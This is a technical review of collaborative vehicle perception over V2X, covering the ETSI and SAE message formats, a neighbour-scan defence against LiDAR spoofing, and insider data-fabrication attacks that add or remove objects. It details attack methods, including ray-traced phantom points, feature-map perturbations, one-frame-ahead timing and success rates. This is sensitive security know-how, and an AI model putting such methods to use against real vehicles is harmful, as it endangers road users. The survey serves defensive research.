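# Shared vehicle perception over V2X: a check on sensor attacks and a new way to attack

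## How vehicles share what they see

Collaborative perception means detecting the objects on a road by combining sensor data from several vehicles or roadside installations. It is also called cooperative perception or collective perception. The data travel by V2X ("vehicle-to-everything"), radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment, networks or pedestrians' devices. Engineers want collaborative perception mainly because a car's own sensors have a limited range and cannot detect what is behind solid objects. It also matters for security, because data from outside could correct a car whose sensors an attacker is deceiving, but could also deceive a car whose sensors work properly.

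Suppose a van is parked just short of a crosswalk, and a pedestrian is stepping out from behind it as an automated car comes up the street. This car is the ego vehicle, the vehicle that receives shared data and decides how to drive. The van hides the pedestrian from the ego vehicle's cameras and from its LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. But a second car, waiting on the far side of the crosswalk, can see her clearly, and so can a camera on the traffic-signal pole. The camera feeds a roadside unit, a fixed radio installation that can broadcast to passing traffic. The second car and the roadside unit are collaborators, meaning that the ego vehicle uses their data.

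Whether they can help depends on what they transmit. The simpler kind of V2X message reports only the sender's own position and motion. In Europe this is the Cooperative Awareness Message, the subject of *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2025) from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Its American counterpart is the Basic Safety Message. These messages would give the ego vehicle the position of the second car, which it can probably detect anyway, but nothing about the pedestrian, who carries no transmitter. The other kind of message lists the objects that the sender's sensors have detected, whether or not those objects have radios, so it can put the pedestrian on the ego vehicle's map.

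### Raw data, feature maps or finished objects

A list of objects is only one of the things that a collaborator could send. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, write the whole process as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$y = g(f(V), f(X_1), \dots, f(X_N)).$$

Here $V$ is the ego vehicle's own sensor data and each $X$ is one collaborator's data. The function $f$ is the processing before transmission, $g$ is the processing after reception, and $y$ is the ego vehicle's final list of detected objects. The three types of fusion differ in how much of the processing happens before transmission.

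In early fusion, the second car does almost no processing before it sends its data. It transmits its raw LiDAR points, and the ego vehicle adds them to its own and runs its detector on the merged cloud. This keeps all the information, including stray points on the pedestrian's legs that would be too few for either car's detector alone. In intermediate fusion, the sender runs the first part of a neural network and transmits the resulting feature map, a grid over the ground with a set of numbers in each cell. The ego vehicle's network combines the maps and finishes the detection. In late fusion, the sender runs its whole detector and transmits only the results, such as the size and position of a box that probably contains a pedestrian.

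Bandwidth falls roughly along the same line. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, dismiss early fusion as needing "impractically high bandwidth", and a rough calculation supports this. 5GAA (2025), an industry association of carmakers and telecommunications firms, simulated direct radio broadcasts in dense traffic. With 90% of vehicles carrying V2X radios, the largest object message the channel could support was about 2,000 bytes, if nine in ten packets had to arrive at a range of 100 metres. Suppose one LiDAR sweep holds 100,000 points at 16 bytes each (round figures, for illustration). That is 1.6 million bytes, or 800 messages of that size, and the scanner produces ten or more sweeps a second.

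Unlike late fusion, intermediate fusion does not automatically save bandwidth over sending the point cloud, though it is usually described as a compromise between bandwidth and accuracy. Zhang, Zhang and Mao give an example of a feature map with around 140,000 cells. If every cell holds dozens of numbers, the uncompressed map is bigger than the point cloud, so any saving depends on how much the sender compresses the map and how many empty cells it leaves out.

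### What the standard messages contain

The published standards for sharing detections define formats for late fusion. In Europe, ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (TS 103 324, June 2023) defines the Collective Perception Message. In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (J3224, August 2022) defines the Sensor Data Sharing Message. Standards catalogues still listed both editions as current in June 2026. China has its own format, the Sensor Sharing Message.

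The European message opens with a reference time and position. It then describes the sender and the objects and, from time to time, the sender's sensors and their fields of view. Each object must have an identifier, a measurement time and a position. Velocity, acceleration, orientation, size, class and age are optional. Confidence comes in several forms. Every component of an object's position or motion carries an error margin at the 95% level, and every class carries a probability, so that a sender can report something as 80% pedestrian and 20% cyclist. There is also an optional score from 0 to 15, the "object perception quality", for how likely it is that the object exists at all:

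$$Q = \left\lfloor \frac{w_d r_d + w_c r_c + w_a r_a}{w_d + w_c + w_a} \right\rfloor$$

The three ratings $r$ also run from 0 to 15, and the $w$ are weights. The age rating $r_a$ gains one point for every 100 milliseconds since the first detection. The confidence rating $r_c$ follows a running average of the detector's confidence, and the detection rating $r_d$ follows a running average of whether each new measurement found the object again. If the pedestrian came into the second car's view 0.6 seconds ago and every measurement has found her at a steady confidence of 0.9, her ratings are 6 for age, 13 for confidence and 15 for detection success. With equal weights, her score is 11.

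A score of 11 is sensible if the sender is honest. But the sender computes every confidence value in the message, including this one, and the ego vehicle doesn't receive the measurements behind the score, so a dishonest sender can write 15 instead.

The receiver of a European message has to infer free space, because the message does not list empty areas. An earlier ETSI study provided for a separate "free space addendum", but under the 2023 standard the sender describes perception regions, areas in which it claims to detect objects with a given confidence. The receiver draws rays from the sender's sensor past the corners of each reported object and treats the area behind the object as shadow. It then counts the parts of a perception region outside all objects and shadows as unoccupied. The sender can also declare that its confidence holds in the shadows, for instance because a radar picks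 up two vehicles driving one behind the other.

In the street scene, then, the second car's message covers the ground behind the van even where it lists nothing there. But a single message need not list every known object. Under ETSI's optional inclusion rules, a car includes a detected vehicle in its message when that vehicle is new, has moved or changed its motion by more than a threshold, or has gone unreported for the maximum interval of one second. Once any pedestrian has gone unreported for half that interval, the next message should include all known pedestrians. A receiver will make mistakes if it assumes the road is empty wherever one message lists no objects, so ETSI tells receivers to keep track of objects from earlier messages.

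The American message also has confidence fields for position, speed and acceleration. 5GAA's recommendations on its fields cover the sender and the detected objects, but not empty ground. The format allows up to 256 objects, but a sender may transmit only one message per interval. Dividing 2,000 bytes among 256 objects leaves fewer than eight bytes for each, too few for a position and speed with their confidences. 5GAA therefore recommends that roadside units rank objects by risk, for example by time to collision, and send the most urgent. A European sender may instead spread its objects over several messages.

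### Two places to attack

One way to attack the system described by the formula above is to corrupt $V$, the ego vehicle's own sensor data. In LiDAR spoofing, the attacker fires laser light at the vehicle's LiDAR so that it records false points or loses real ones. An attacker can also place a physical adversarial object on the road or on another vehicle, with a shape that makes a detector miss or misread it. These attacks work even on cars without a V2X radio, and they require equipment or an object at the scene.

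The other way is to corrupt one of the terms $f(X)$ by sending false perception data from a vehicle or unit that is an accepted participant. This is called data fabrication. The attacker is an insider with valid credentials, so the false messages pass the signature check. Zhang and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the attacker physically controls at least one participating vehicle, including its software and sensors, but cannot break any cryptography. The attacker doesn't need to, because the data are changed before the vehicle packs and signs them. The resulting signature is genuine, but it establishes only that the sender is allowed to send such messages, not that a reported pedestrian exists.

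The skill needed to fabricate data depends on the type of fusion. In early fusion, the false points have to look like something a real LiDAR could have recorded, with plausible density and shadows. In intermediate fusion, the false features have to affect the ego vehicle's output even after its network combines them with features from honest vehicles. Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the most challenging setting. Late fusion takes no skill, since the attacker only has to enter a false bounding box, so security researchers have concentrated on early and intermediate fusion. I think this matters when reading their results, because the formats that road authorities and carmakers have standardized are for late fusion, where fabrication is trivial.

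If the van in the crosswalk example were gone, the pedestrian would be in the open, but someone at the kerb could still hide her by aiming a laser at the ego vehicle and wiping out the LiDAR points on her body. The ego vehicle's LiDAR would then show an empty crosswalk. The second car scans the crosswalk from the other side, where the laser does not reach its sensor, so its message would still list a pedestrian. The two reports would conflict, and the ego vehicle could slow down even without knowing which was wrong. It could do the same if the laser created a phantom car in its lane and the second car reported that stretch of road as covered and empty. An adversarial object is harder to catch this way because every car scans the same object, and it may fool the second car's detector too.

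If the van again blocks the ego vehicle's view and the second car is the insider, the second car can report a pedestrian who does not exist, making the ego vehicle brake hard with traffic behind it. It can also leave out the real pedestrian. In late fusion, omission alone does limited harm, since a car that treats the ground behind the van as unknown is no worse off than a car without V2X. Omission is dangerous when the message also claims to cover that ground, because it then amounts to a report that the ground is free. The attacker can also send a box for the pedestrian slightly away from her true position. Detectors commonly merge overlapping boxes by keeping the one with the highest score, and the sender chooses the score, so the false box can replace one from an honest sender.

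The insider is hard to catch because the van blocks the ego vehicle's view. Shared data are most useful where the ego vehicle's own sensors do not reach, but there it has no data of its own to check them against. It can still use the roadside camera, but if the camera reports a pedestrian where the second car reports free ground, the ego vehicle has to decide which report is wrong. ETSI's standard mentions in a single sentence that manipulated data may be detected given "a sufficient number of independent sources that maintain integrity". It does not specify how many sources are sufficient or what makes them independent.

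### Demonstrations and deployment

The hidden pedestrian is a standard test case in the field. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2023) is a concept and test procedure for this situation, and the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has staged it with real vehicles. FHWA's *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages*, a 2026 brief, describes a simulation and a live run at the ITS World Congress in Atlanta in August 2025. In the live run, an emergency vehicle took the place of the van. A mounted camera detected a pedestrian crossing in front of it, a roadside unit broadcast the detection in the J3224 format, and an automated car approaching from behind yielded to the pedestrian despite having no line of sight. More than 500 people joined the ride-along event. In simulation, the method cut pedestrian collisions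 by up to 98%, but this is the best figure from specific test scenarios, not an estimate for ordinary streets.

The brief reports no attack on the system. As FHWA describes the live run, the car yielded based on a roadside detection, with no second source in view of the pedestrian. That response is appropriate when the camera is working and has not been compromised, but an insider could exploit the car's reliance on a single source.

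Little of this is routine service yet. 5GAA simulated object messages from roadside units partly to find out whether they would disturb the safety services "already operating" in the same band, which it took to be vehicles' position messages and traffic lights' signal-timing messages. It found largely no significant effect on either. So in early 2025 the industry still regarded position and signal-timing messages as established and object messages as new. 5GAA also notes that the European standard lets each implementer choose the message interval and the rules for which objects to include, and that nobody has investigated how different choices would work together.

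The American documents are at a similar stage. SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (October 2025) is an information report that sorts possible uses into categories. FHWA's brief names no production car or permanent roadside site that shares detected objects. The future work it lists includes testing under delay, packet loss and sensor error, and finding a route from demonstrations to "deployment-ready solutions". Carmakers and road agencies may well be running services that these documents do not cover, so the documents cannot be used to count cars or intersections. They do show that the standard message works from end to end when the participants are honest.

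## Using neighbours' scans to expose LiDAR spoofing

A laser aimed at one car's LiDAR corrupts that car's scan but not the scans of the cars around it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this difference to design a defence in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied data fabrication in the same year.) In their scheme, a car requests raw LiDAR scans from its neighbours, compares them with its own, and steers around the obstacles that remain after the comparison. When they presented the paper at a vehicle-security symposium in February 2023, they knew of no earlier work that used shared sensor data against LiDAR spoofing. They supported the idea with a proof and a handful of simulated scenes. Because the neighbours send raw points, the scheme is a form of early fusion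 and shares its bandwidth problem.

### How the comparison works

Here, car A is the ego vehicle and car B is its neighbour. Car A first removes every point that belongs to a wall or other fixed structure on its stored map. It then removes ground points, which are those no higher than a small error bound. An object detector draws boxes around the objects it recognizes among the remaining points. Car A keeps any points outside the boxes for a separate test.

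Next, car A works out which ground each obstacle covers or hides. It projects each of the obstacle's points straight down onto the road. It also extends the line from the LiDAR through each point until the line meets the road, which gives the far edge of the obstacle's shadow. The obstacle's occupied area $U$ is the smallest convex shape that contains both sets of projected points:

$$U = \operatorname{conv}(P \cup S)$$

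Here $P$ is the set of points projected downwards, and $S$ is the set of points projected along the laser beams. Car A widens the shape to allow for measurement noise and the gaps between neighbouring laser points. It then does the same calculation on B's scan, so it relies on B only for measurements.

Car A can now test whether its own points lie inside the occupied area from B's scan. It classifies the boxed obstacles one at a time, removing each one's points before moving to the next, and then tests any points left over.

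| Car A's points | Where they lie | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a detection box | At least partly outside B's occupied area | False obstacle |
| Inside a detection box | Entirely inside B's occupied area | Real obstacle |
| Outside every box | At least partly outside B's occupied area | Hidden obstacle |
| Outside every box | Entirely inside B's occupied area | Hidden obstacle or physical adversarial object |

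Shadows count as occupied because B's scan cannot disprove an obstacle that A detects where B cannot see.

In the last step, car A computes the unsafe region, the ground that it must not enter. This is the overlap between all the occupied areas from A's scan and all those from B's:

$$\text{unsafe region} = \Big(\bigcup_k U_{Ak}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_m U_{Bm}\Big)$$

Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a real obstacle on ground that both scans cover always stays inside this overlap, provided the attack is one of the kinds they model. The controller then plans a short distance ahead, keeping the car near the middle of its lane subject to the constraint

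$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the car's state at step $t$ and $h$ is positive outside the unsafe region and zero at its edge. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and $h$ is now 5, it cannot fall below 4 at the next step or below 3.2 at the one after. The car can approach the edge more and more slowly but cannot cross it.

### A false obstacle ten metres ahead

Suppose car A's LiDAR is at the point (0, 0), 2 metres above the road, and the car is driving along the x-axis. Car B is coming the other way at (30, 3.5). A spoofer makes A's LiDAR record an obstacle at x = 10 that is 1 metre wide and 1.5 metres tall.

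A laser beam passing through the top of this phantom drops half a metre in its first 10 metres, so it reaches the road at 40 metres, where the shadow is four times as wide as the phantom. The occupied area is therefore a trapezoid with corners at (10, −0.5), (10, 0.5), (40, 2) and (40, −2). Without a second source, car A would have to treat that whole 30-metre strip of its lane as unsafe.

Car B is about 20 metres from the phantom's position and has a clear view of it. B's scan contains only road there, and ground removal deletes those points, so B's occupied area doesn't include that spot. Because all of the phantom's points lie outside B's occupied area, car A classifies the obstacle as false. That leaves no points in A's trapezoid, so the controller has nothing to avoid.

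The result changes if a parked van blocks B's view of the spot. The phantom then lies in the van's shadow, which is part of B's occupied area, so car A classifies it as real and brakes unnecessarily. A neighbour can therefore rule out a phantom only in areas it can see, though the mistake in this case is a cautious one.

### Obstacles that disappear

In the paper's model of a hidden obstacle, the spoofer places false points between the LiDAR and an obstacle such as a pedestrian. The LiDAR records the false points and discards the later reflection from the pedestrian. The detector draws no box around the false points because they don't resemble any object. They remain in the scan as leftover points, and their shadow covers the pedestrian.

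The paper distinguishes three cases by how much of the false points' location B can see. If B sees all of it, the false points lie entirely on ground that B's scan shows as free. If B sees part of it, they overlap B's occupied area. If B sees none of it because the pedestrian blocks the view, they lie entirely within her shadow in B's scan. In each case, both occupied areas contain the pedestrian, so she stays in the unsafe region.

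A physical adversarial object gives the same result as the case in which B sees nothing. The object is real, so both scans contain its points, but the detector draws no box. The decision tree cannot distinguish these two attacks, although the paper's conclusion describes it as doing so. This makes no difference to the controller, since the ground is unsafe either way.

The authors grant that one adversarial object can affect several LiDARs. This does less damage here than one might expect, because the method looks for anything that stands above the road, whether or not a detector recognizes it. An object that fools both cars' detectors still reflects laser light. (An object built to look different from different sides is a harder problem.)

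Car A doesn't need B's scan to raise the alarm in any of these cases. The decision tree treats any leftover point as a sign of attack and uses B's scan only to help classify the attack and locate the obstacle. On a real street this rule would probably cause many false alarms, since a shrub or cardboard box that is missing from the map and not recognized by the detector would also leave such points.

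A more serious problem is that some removal attacks leave no points in front of the obstacle. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that move an object's points far away, or closer to the sensor than its minimum distance. A's scan may then contain nothing whose shadow covers the pedestrian. B's scan still shows her, but the unsafe region includes only ground occupied in both scans, so it excludes her.

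The same thing can happen if the attacker aims at B. Suppose the laser erases the pedestrian from B's scan while A detects her normally. The points A records from her now lie on ground that is empty in B's scan, so A classifies a real pedestrian as a false obstacle and removes her from the unsafe region. A would have been safer without the defence. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that a removal attack adds points in front of its target. A car could instead avoid every obstacle that appears in either scan, but then it would also brake for every false one.

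### What the simulation tested

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the method on four scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with two cars, A and B, 20 metres apart. One scene had a pedestrian 12 metres in front of A and no attack. In another, they injected a false cylinder, 1 metre in radius, 8 metres ahead of A. In the other two, they hid the pedestrian behind a cylinder of random noise at the same distance. The cylinder had a radius of 1.3 metres in one scene, where B could see part of it, and 0.4 metres in the other, where the pedestrian blocked B's view of it.

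The method classified all four scenes correctly. It removed the false cylinder from the unsafe region and kept the pedestrian in it. In a separate run, the controller drove a simulated car about 9.5 metres to its goal around an unsafe region bounded by 14 straight edges.

These results show that the geometry works in simple scenes, but they don't include a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The simulations left out the adversarial object and the hidden obstacle whose false points B can see in full. The simulated removal attack replaced true measurements with noise, as the proof assumes, so the results don't show what happens when the points disappear instead.

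The check also doesn't allow for motion between scans. Two LiDARs that each complete ten sweeps a second can record the same moving car up to 0.1 seconds apart, and at 50 km/h it travels 1.4 metres in that time. The margin around an occupied area allows only for noise and gaps between points, so part of a real car could stick out of B's occupied area. A single point outside is enough for A to classify the car as false.

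The method also needs both cars to know where they are, and the paper excludes attacks on positioning. But LiDAR spoofing can also disrupt positioning. In road tests with ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres in three popular LiDAR-based localization algorithms. If car A's position is wrong by that much, the two scans no longer line up, and real obstacles can look false.

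### Can a spoofer reach two cars at once?

The defence relies on the assumption that a spoofer can deceive only one LiDAR at a time. Zhang, Li and colleagues made this assumption because the spoofing lasers of the day covered a very narrow angle, and deceiving several cars believably would have required several devices and burdensome coordination.

Spoofing equipment has improved since then. Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that tracked the LiDAR on a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. It hid a pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres from her, the braking distance they give for that speed. In a slower test, a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware hit an inflatable car it had failed to detect. Each device tracks only one LiDAR. The team didn't test several devices together, but considers it "not technically difficult" to attack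 several LiDARs on a vehicle that way. They put the cost of one device at $2,300, not counting laboratory instruments.

If several devices can attack several LiDARs on one car, they could presumably also attack LiDARs on two cars. Hiding a real object would be easier than injecting a phantom one, because each device only has to remove the object from its own target's scan, while a phantom has to appear at the same spot on the road from two directions. Injecting a phantom also requires a predictable scan pattern, and many newer LiDARs randomize their timing.

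No published experiment seems to have done either to two vehicles at once. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which attacks a vehicle's positioning, assumes a single device on one target's route. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes an attack that uses electromagnetic signals instead of laser light. It needs little aiming and hid objects in 83.5% of 200 attempts on a moving car, but only from within 4 metres. A single transmitter is therefore unlikely to reach two cars that view a pedestrian from opposite sides.

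The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that the attack is hard, because few researchers have looked for one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers but covered only attacks on single vehicles. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, found that most of the 48 studies they examined attacked a single type of sensor, and that real-world testing was limited.

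Attackers have begun to coordinate attacks across one car's sensors, at least on recorded data. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) altered 400 scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, so that the camera image and the LiDAR points showed the same false object. The perception model accepted the object in 85.5% of cases. The test involved no physical spoofing, but it shows why agreement between two sources is poor evidence if one attacker can reach both.

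An attacker who gets malicious code into a LiDAR may be able to corrupt its scans without aiming lasers at it. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studies such code and recommends protecting the sensor's software first, with consistency checks between sensors only as a secondary layer. Many cars can use the same LiDAR model and software, so one compromised update could in principle affect both A and B.

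The 2023 paper also assumes that at most one attack occurs. With two devices, an attacker could create a phantom in A's scan and fill B's scan with noise in the phantom's direction. Even if the noise didn't look like an object, its shadow would cover the phantom's position, so B's scan could no longer disprove the phantom.

The threat model also leaves out a neighbour that sends false data, although such a neighbour could make A discard a real pedestrian by deleting her from the scan it sends.

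### Roadside sensors as the second source

A roadside unit with its own LiDAR could replace car B. *WIP: Infrastructure-Aided Defense for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed this ten months before the neighbour-scan paper. Roadside sensors would report the objects and vehicles they detect, and a car would compare these reports with its own perception and estimated position.

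They also calculated how accurate the roadside sensor must be. A narrow local road has lanes 2.7 metres wide, and their example car is 2.12 metres wide, which leaves 0.58 metres. If an obstacle's reported position is wrong by more than that, the car may be unable to avoid it even though it seems to be in the next lane. For checking the car's own position, the limit is 0.29 metres, because a car in the middle of its lane has only that much room on each side.

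Luo and colleagues then measured the accuracy on a test road more than a kilometre long, with roadside LiDAR along its whole length. The median error in a vehicle's position was 0.68 metres with one detection model and 0.82 metres with another. Both exceed even the looser limit, and the method favoured low errors, because in each frame the researchers used the detection closest to the true position. Errors of this size would hardly matter for deciding whether anything is 10 metres ahead, as in the example above, but they do matter for deciding which lane it is in.

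The experiment did not include an attack, and there seems to be no published test in which a roadside sensor catches LiDAR spoofing. The closest work addresses other problems. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) proposes checking for false satellite positions against independent data from roadside units, and assumes that data is secure. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) uses a roadside LiDAR as an outside reference for reviewing near misses, and claims that its pilot shows feasibility but not definitive reliability.

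Roadside sensors can also report phantom objects without any attacker. In *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), researchers shook a roadside LiDAR to imitate wind until its filter for static objects failed. Of the 51 objects the system tracked during the experiment, three were vegetation misclassified as two cars and a motorcycle. The system gave each of the three a mean probability of existing below 35%, while real objects stayed above 50%, so a receiver that gets these probabilities could screen out such errors.

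A roadside sensor may even be easier to attack than one on a car. Luo and colleagues point out that it doesn't move, so an attacker can aim a laser at it without a tracking system. *Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (2021) therefore considers the opposite check, in which the car looks for signs of tampering in the objects that roadside cameras report. It proposes monitoring each source separately, so that the car can exclude a compromised one before combining the data.

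## A participant that adds and removes objects

The neighbour-scan defence works only if the neighbour sends what its LiDAR recorded. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), published two years before that defence, tested how much damage one dishonest participant could do to intermediate fusion, in which vehicles exchange feature maps.

The attacking vehicle in the experiment computes an unaltered feature map $m$ from its own scan, then sends $m + \delta$. The perturbation $\delta$ changes each number in the map by at most 0.1. Within that limit, the attacker picks the changes that do the most damage across the victim's whole view. These changes lower the scores of boxes around real objects and raise the scores of boxes on empty ground. Random changes of the same size had no effect on detection.

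Tu and colleagues measured the damage by average precision (AP), a score for object detectors that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. A perfect detector scores 100. They counted a box as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was above 0.7. IoU is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, so it is 0 for boxes that don't overlap and 1 for identical boxes.

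| Vehicles sharing data, including one attacker | AP without the attack | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.19 | 7.55 |
| 4 | 89.93 | 52.31 |
| 6 | 92.94 | 76.18 |

The attack weakens as honest vehicles join because the victim's network averages the maps it receives. The false map has a weight of one half in a plain average of two maps, but only one sixth in an average of six. When Tu and colleagues replaced the averaging with a median, which a single extreme value affects little, AP under attack with six vehicles rose to 86.30. The change made the detector slightly worse in normal use, lowering AP from 92.94 to 90.75.

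Adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked examples, worked even better. With two vehicles, the trained network scored 83.44 under attack, slightly above the original network's score when it wasn't attacked. But the defense is weaker against attacks that weren't covered in training. With four vehicles, a network trained against one attacker scored 90.00 against one attacker and only 75.28 against three who coordinated their changes.

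AP describes a whole scene, but someone who wants to cause a crash needs to control only one place in it. Zhang and colleagues, who studied data fabrication, tested the 2021 attack's ability to do this in simulated traffic. It added an object at a place chosen in advance in 21.7% of cases and removed one in 14.0%. On average, it produced 56.2 false detections and 3.6 missed objects per frame (one LiDAR sweep). Many of the false cars stood off the road or faced the wrong way for their lane, so a person or a simple program could easily notice the attack.

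### Attacking one place on the road

Zhang and colleagues then designed attacks that a real participant could aim and carry out in time, and presented them at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024. Their attacker is an insider with one vehicle, and the other vehicles nearby are honest. If $A$ is the attacker's own sensor data, the ego vehicle's list of detected objects becomes

$$y' = g(f(V), f(A) + \delta, f(X_1), \dots, f(X_N)).$$

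The attacker controls only the term $f(A) + \delta$. In the crosswalk scene, the dishonest second car would send this term and the roadside unit would send $f(X_1)$. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ that best adds or removes an object at the chosen place, but the data must look like something an honest vehicle could send and must arrive on time.

For intermediate fusion, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the whole neural network. This is reasonable, because a vehicle has to run the network to take part. Tu and colleagues found that the attack was much weaker when they computed the changes on a substitute network. With two vehicles, AP fell only from 82.19 to 81.31. When they trained the substitute to imitate intercepted feature maps, AP fell to 72.45, compared with 7.55 using the real network.

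Secrecy would help less in early fusion, because an attacker can add an object without any access to the network and only needs to be able to run it and read its output to remove one.

### Making false data look real

A LiDAR fires its beams at known angles, and in the simple case each beam records one point on the first surface it hits. To add a car, the attacker's software places a 3D car model in the attacker's real scan and calculates where the beams would have hit it. It then replaces the points those beams recorded with the calculated ones. The false car therefore has about the right point density for its distance and a realistic shadow.

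Detectors respond more strongly when the points are dense and cover more of an object's surface, so in the finished attack Zhang and colleagues let some beams pass through the front of the car model and record a point further back. Each beam still gives only one point, but a solid car would not produce all of these points. This change increased the share of simulated scenarios in which the attack added a car from 70.3% to 86.0%.

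Removing a car is harder, because the attacker can delete it from its own scan but not from anyone else's. Replacing the attacker's points on a car with points on bare road made the car disappear from the victim's detections only about 5% of the time. The method that works instead surrounds the real car with added points from an odd shape, optimized in advance to get a low score from the detector. The other participants' points on the car are still in the merged cloud, but the detector no longer recognizes a car there.

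Removal depends heavily on the physically impossible points. When the attacker used the odd shape but only first-surface points, removal succeeded in 6.7% of scenarios according to the paper's results table, or 17% according to its discussion. The full attack, which includes the impossible points, succeeded in 87.3%. A receiver could therefore look for points behind a surface the beam should not have passed through.

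With intermediate fusion, if the attacker edits its points as before and computes a feature map from them, the honest participants' maps mostly override its changes. Simple versions of this attack added an object in 36.3% of scenarios and removed one in 3.7%. The attacker therefore changes the feature map directly. It can limit the changes to the cells around the target, which covered a 5-metre by 5-metre square in these tests.

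To add an object, the attacker adjusts those features to make the following sum as low as possible:

$$L_{\text{add}} = \sum_z \operatorname{IoU}(z, z_t)\,\log(1 - s_z)$$

Here $z$ is a box that the victim's network proposes, $s_z$ is the network's confidence in that box, and $z_t$ is the box the attacker wants. A proposal that matches the target exactly contributes about −0.1 at a confidence of 0.1 and about −2.3 at 0.9, so lowering the sum raises the network's confidence in the false object. Boxes that don't overlap the target contribute nothing, whereas the 2021 attack tried to corrupt boxes everywhere. To remove an object, the attacker reverses the sign.

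Zhang and colleagues keep the altered features within the range they measured in ordinary scenes, but they don't impose a tight limit like the 0.1 in the earlier attack. They argue that a receiver has little to check, since a feature value has no explicit spatial meaning. A receiver can treat a LiDAR point behind a solid surface as suspicious, but it has no comparable rule for one number in a feature map.

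The changes spread beyond the square because later layers of the network mix neighbouring cells. Detection accuracy away from the target fell by 2.0% when the attacker added an object and by 3.9% when it removed one. In early fusion, it fell by 0.5% or less.

### Preparing one frame ahead

The LiDARs complete a sweep every 100 milliseconds. To fit $\delta$ exactly to the current frame, the attacker would first have to get the victim's data from that frame and then compute $\delta$, and by then the victim would have finished its own detection. Zhang and colleagues consider the 2021 attack unrealistic partly because it assumes that the attacker has everyone's current feature maps.

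The paper's own attacker calculates a perturbation from the previous frame. After its next sweep, it moves the perturbation to the target's new position and sends the result without noticeable delay. This works because a street changes little in a tenth of a second. If the target has moved three cells along the feature map, the attacker moves the altered block three cells too. In early fusion, it moves the false points in the same way.

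The attacker has to finish the calculation within one sweep. For early fusion, tracing the beams took 54 milliseconds on average and choosing the points took less than 3. For intermediate fusion, one round of optimization took 67 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and the whole attack took 89.

One round of optimization is normally too little for a strong attack, so the attacker carries the perturbation over from frame to frame and improves it each round. Tu and colleagues had used the same idea. In their tests with two vehicles, AP under attack was 7.55 when they reused the previous perturbation and 56.98 when they started afresh each time. Zhang and colleagues also start from an edited point cloud, which gives the optimization a rough version of the false object to work on. Adding an object succeeded in 90.0% of scenarios with this starting point and 56.7% without it.

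Radio delay leaves the attacker less than 100 milliseconds. The attacker must receive the other vehicles' maps before it can optimize, and its own map must then reach the victim, so Zhang and colleagues subtract two transmission delays from the available time. If all 89 milliseconds have to fit into the remaining time, each transmission can take at most 5.5 milliseconds. If only the 67-millisecond optimization has to fit, the limit is 16.5 milliseconds. Feature maps are large, so a congested channel could make the attacker late, though a faster processor would save some time.

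Ordinary errors did not help the victim much. Randomly delaying sweeps by 100 milliseconds had very little effect on the attacks, as did position errors of up to 0.2 metres. Dropping 10% of all transmissions lowered the success rate by 10 to 20%, at least partly because the attacker's own data failed to arrive.

### Whether an honest detection survives

The main test used 300 scenarios for each goal, taken from OPV2V, a public dataset of simulated traffic. Each scenario had three to five connected vehicles, including one attacker and one victim, and the target was always less than 30 metres from the victim. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

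| Type of fusion | Adding an object | Removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Late | 98.7% | 0.3% |

(The paper is not entirely consistent about these tests. Its appendix gives 93.0% for removal in intermediate fusion, and its introduction counts 211 scenarios.)

The 0.3% in the last row is one scenario in 300. In late fusion, every honest vehicle runs its own detector before any of the attacker's data are added. If an honest vehicle has detected a pedestrian, its message contains a box for her, and the attacker can't remove that box by leaving her out of its own message. In early and intermediate fusion, the honest vehicle sends sensor data or features instead of boxes. The ego vehicle combines these with the attacker's and runs one detector on the result, so false data can change which objects it detects from the true data.

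Zhang and colleagues' results with another network, FPV-RCNN, support this explanation. FPV-RCNN uses intermediate fusion but also combines proposed boxes at a second stage, much as late fusion does. Objects were hard to remove from its output too. Success rates stayed about the same with the other intermediate-fusion networks they tested.

Late fusion therefore does worst against added objects and by far the best against removed ones. On this evidence, the late-fusion formats that ETSI and SAE International have standardized are more vulnerable to the less dangerous attack, since a needless stop usually does less harm than hitting an undetected pedestrian. The protection against removal disappears if no honest participant detects the object.

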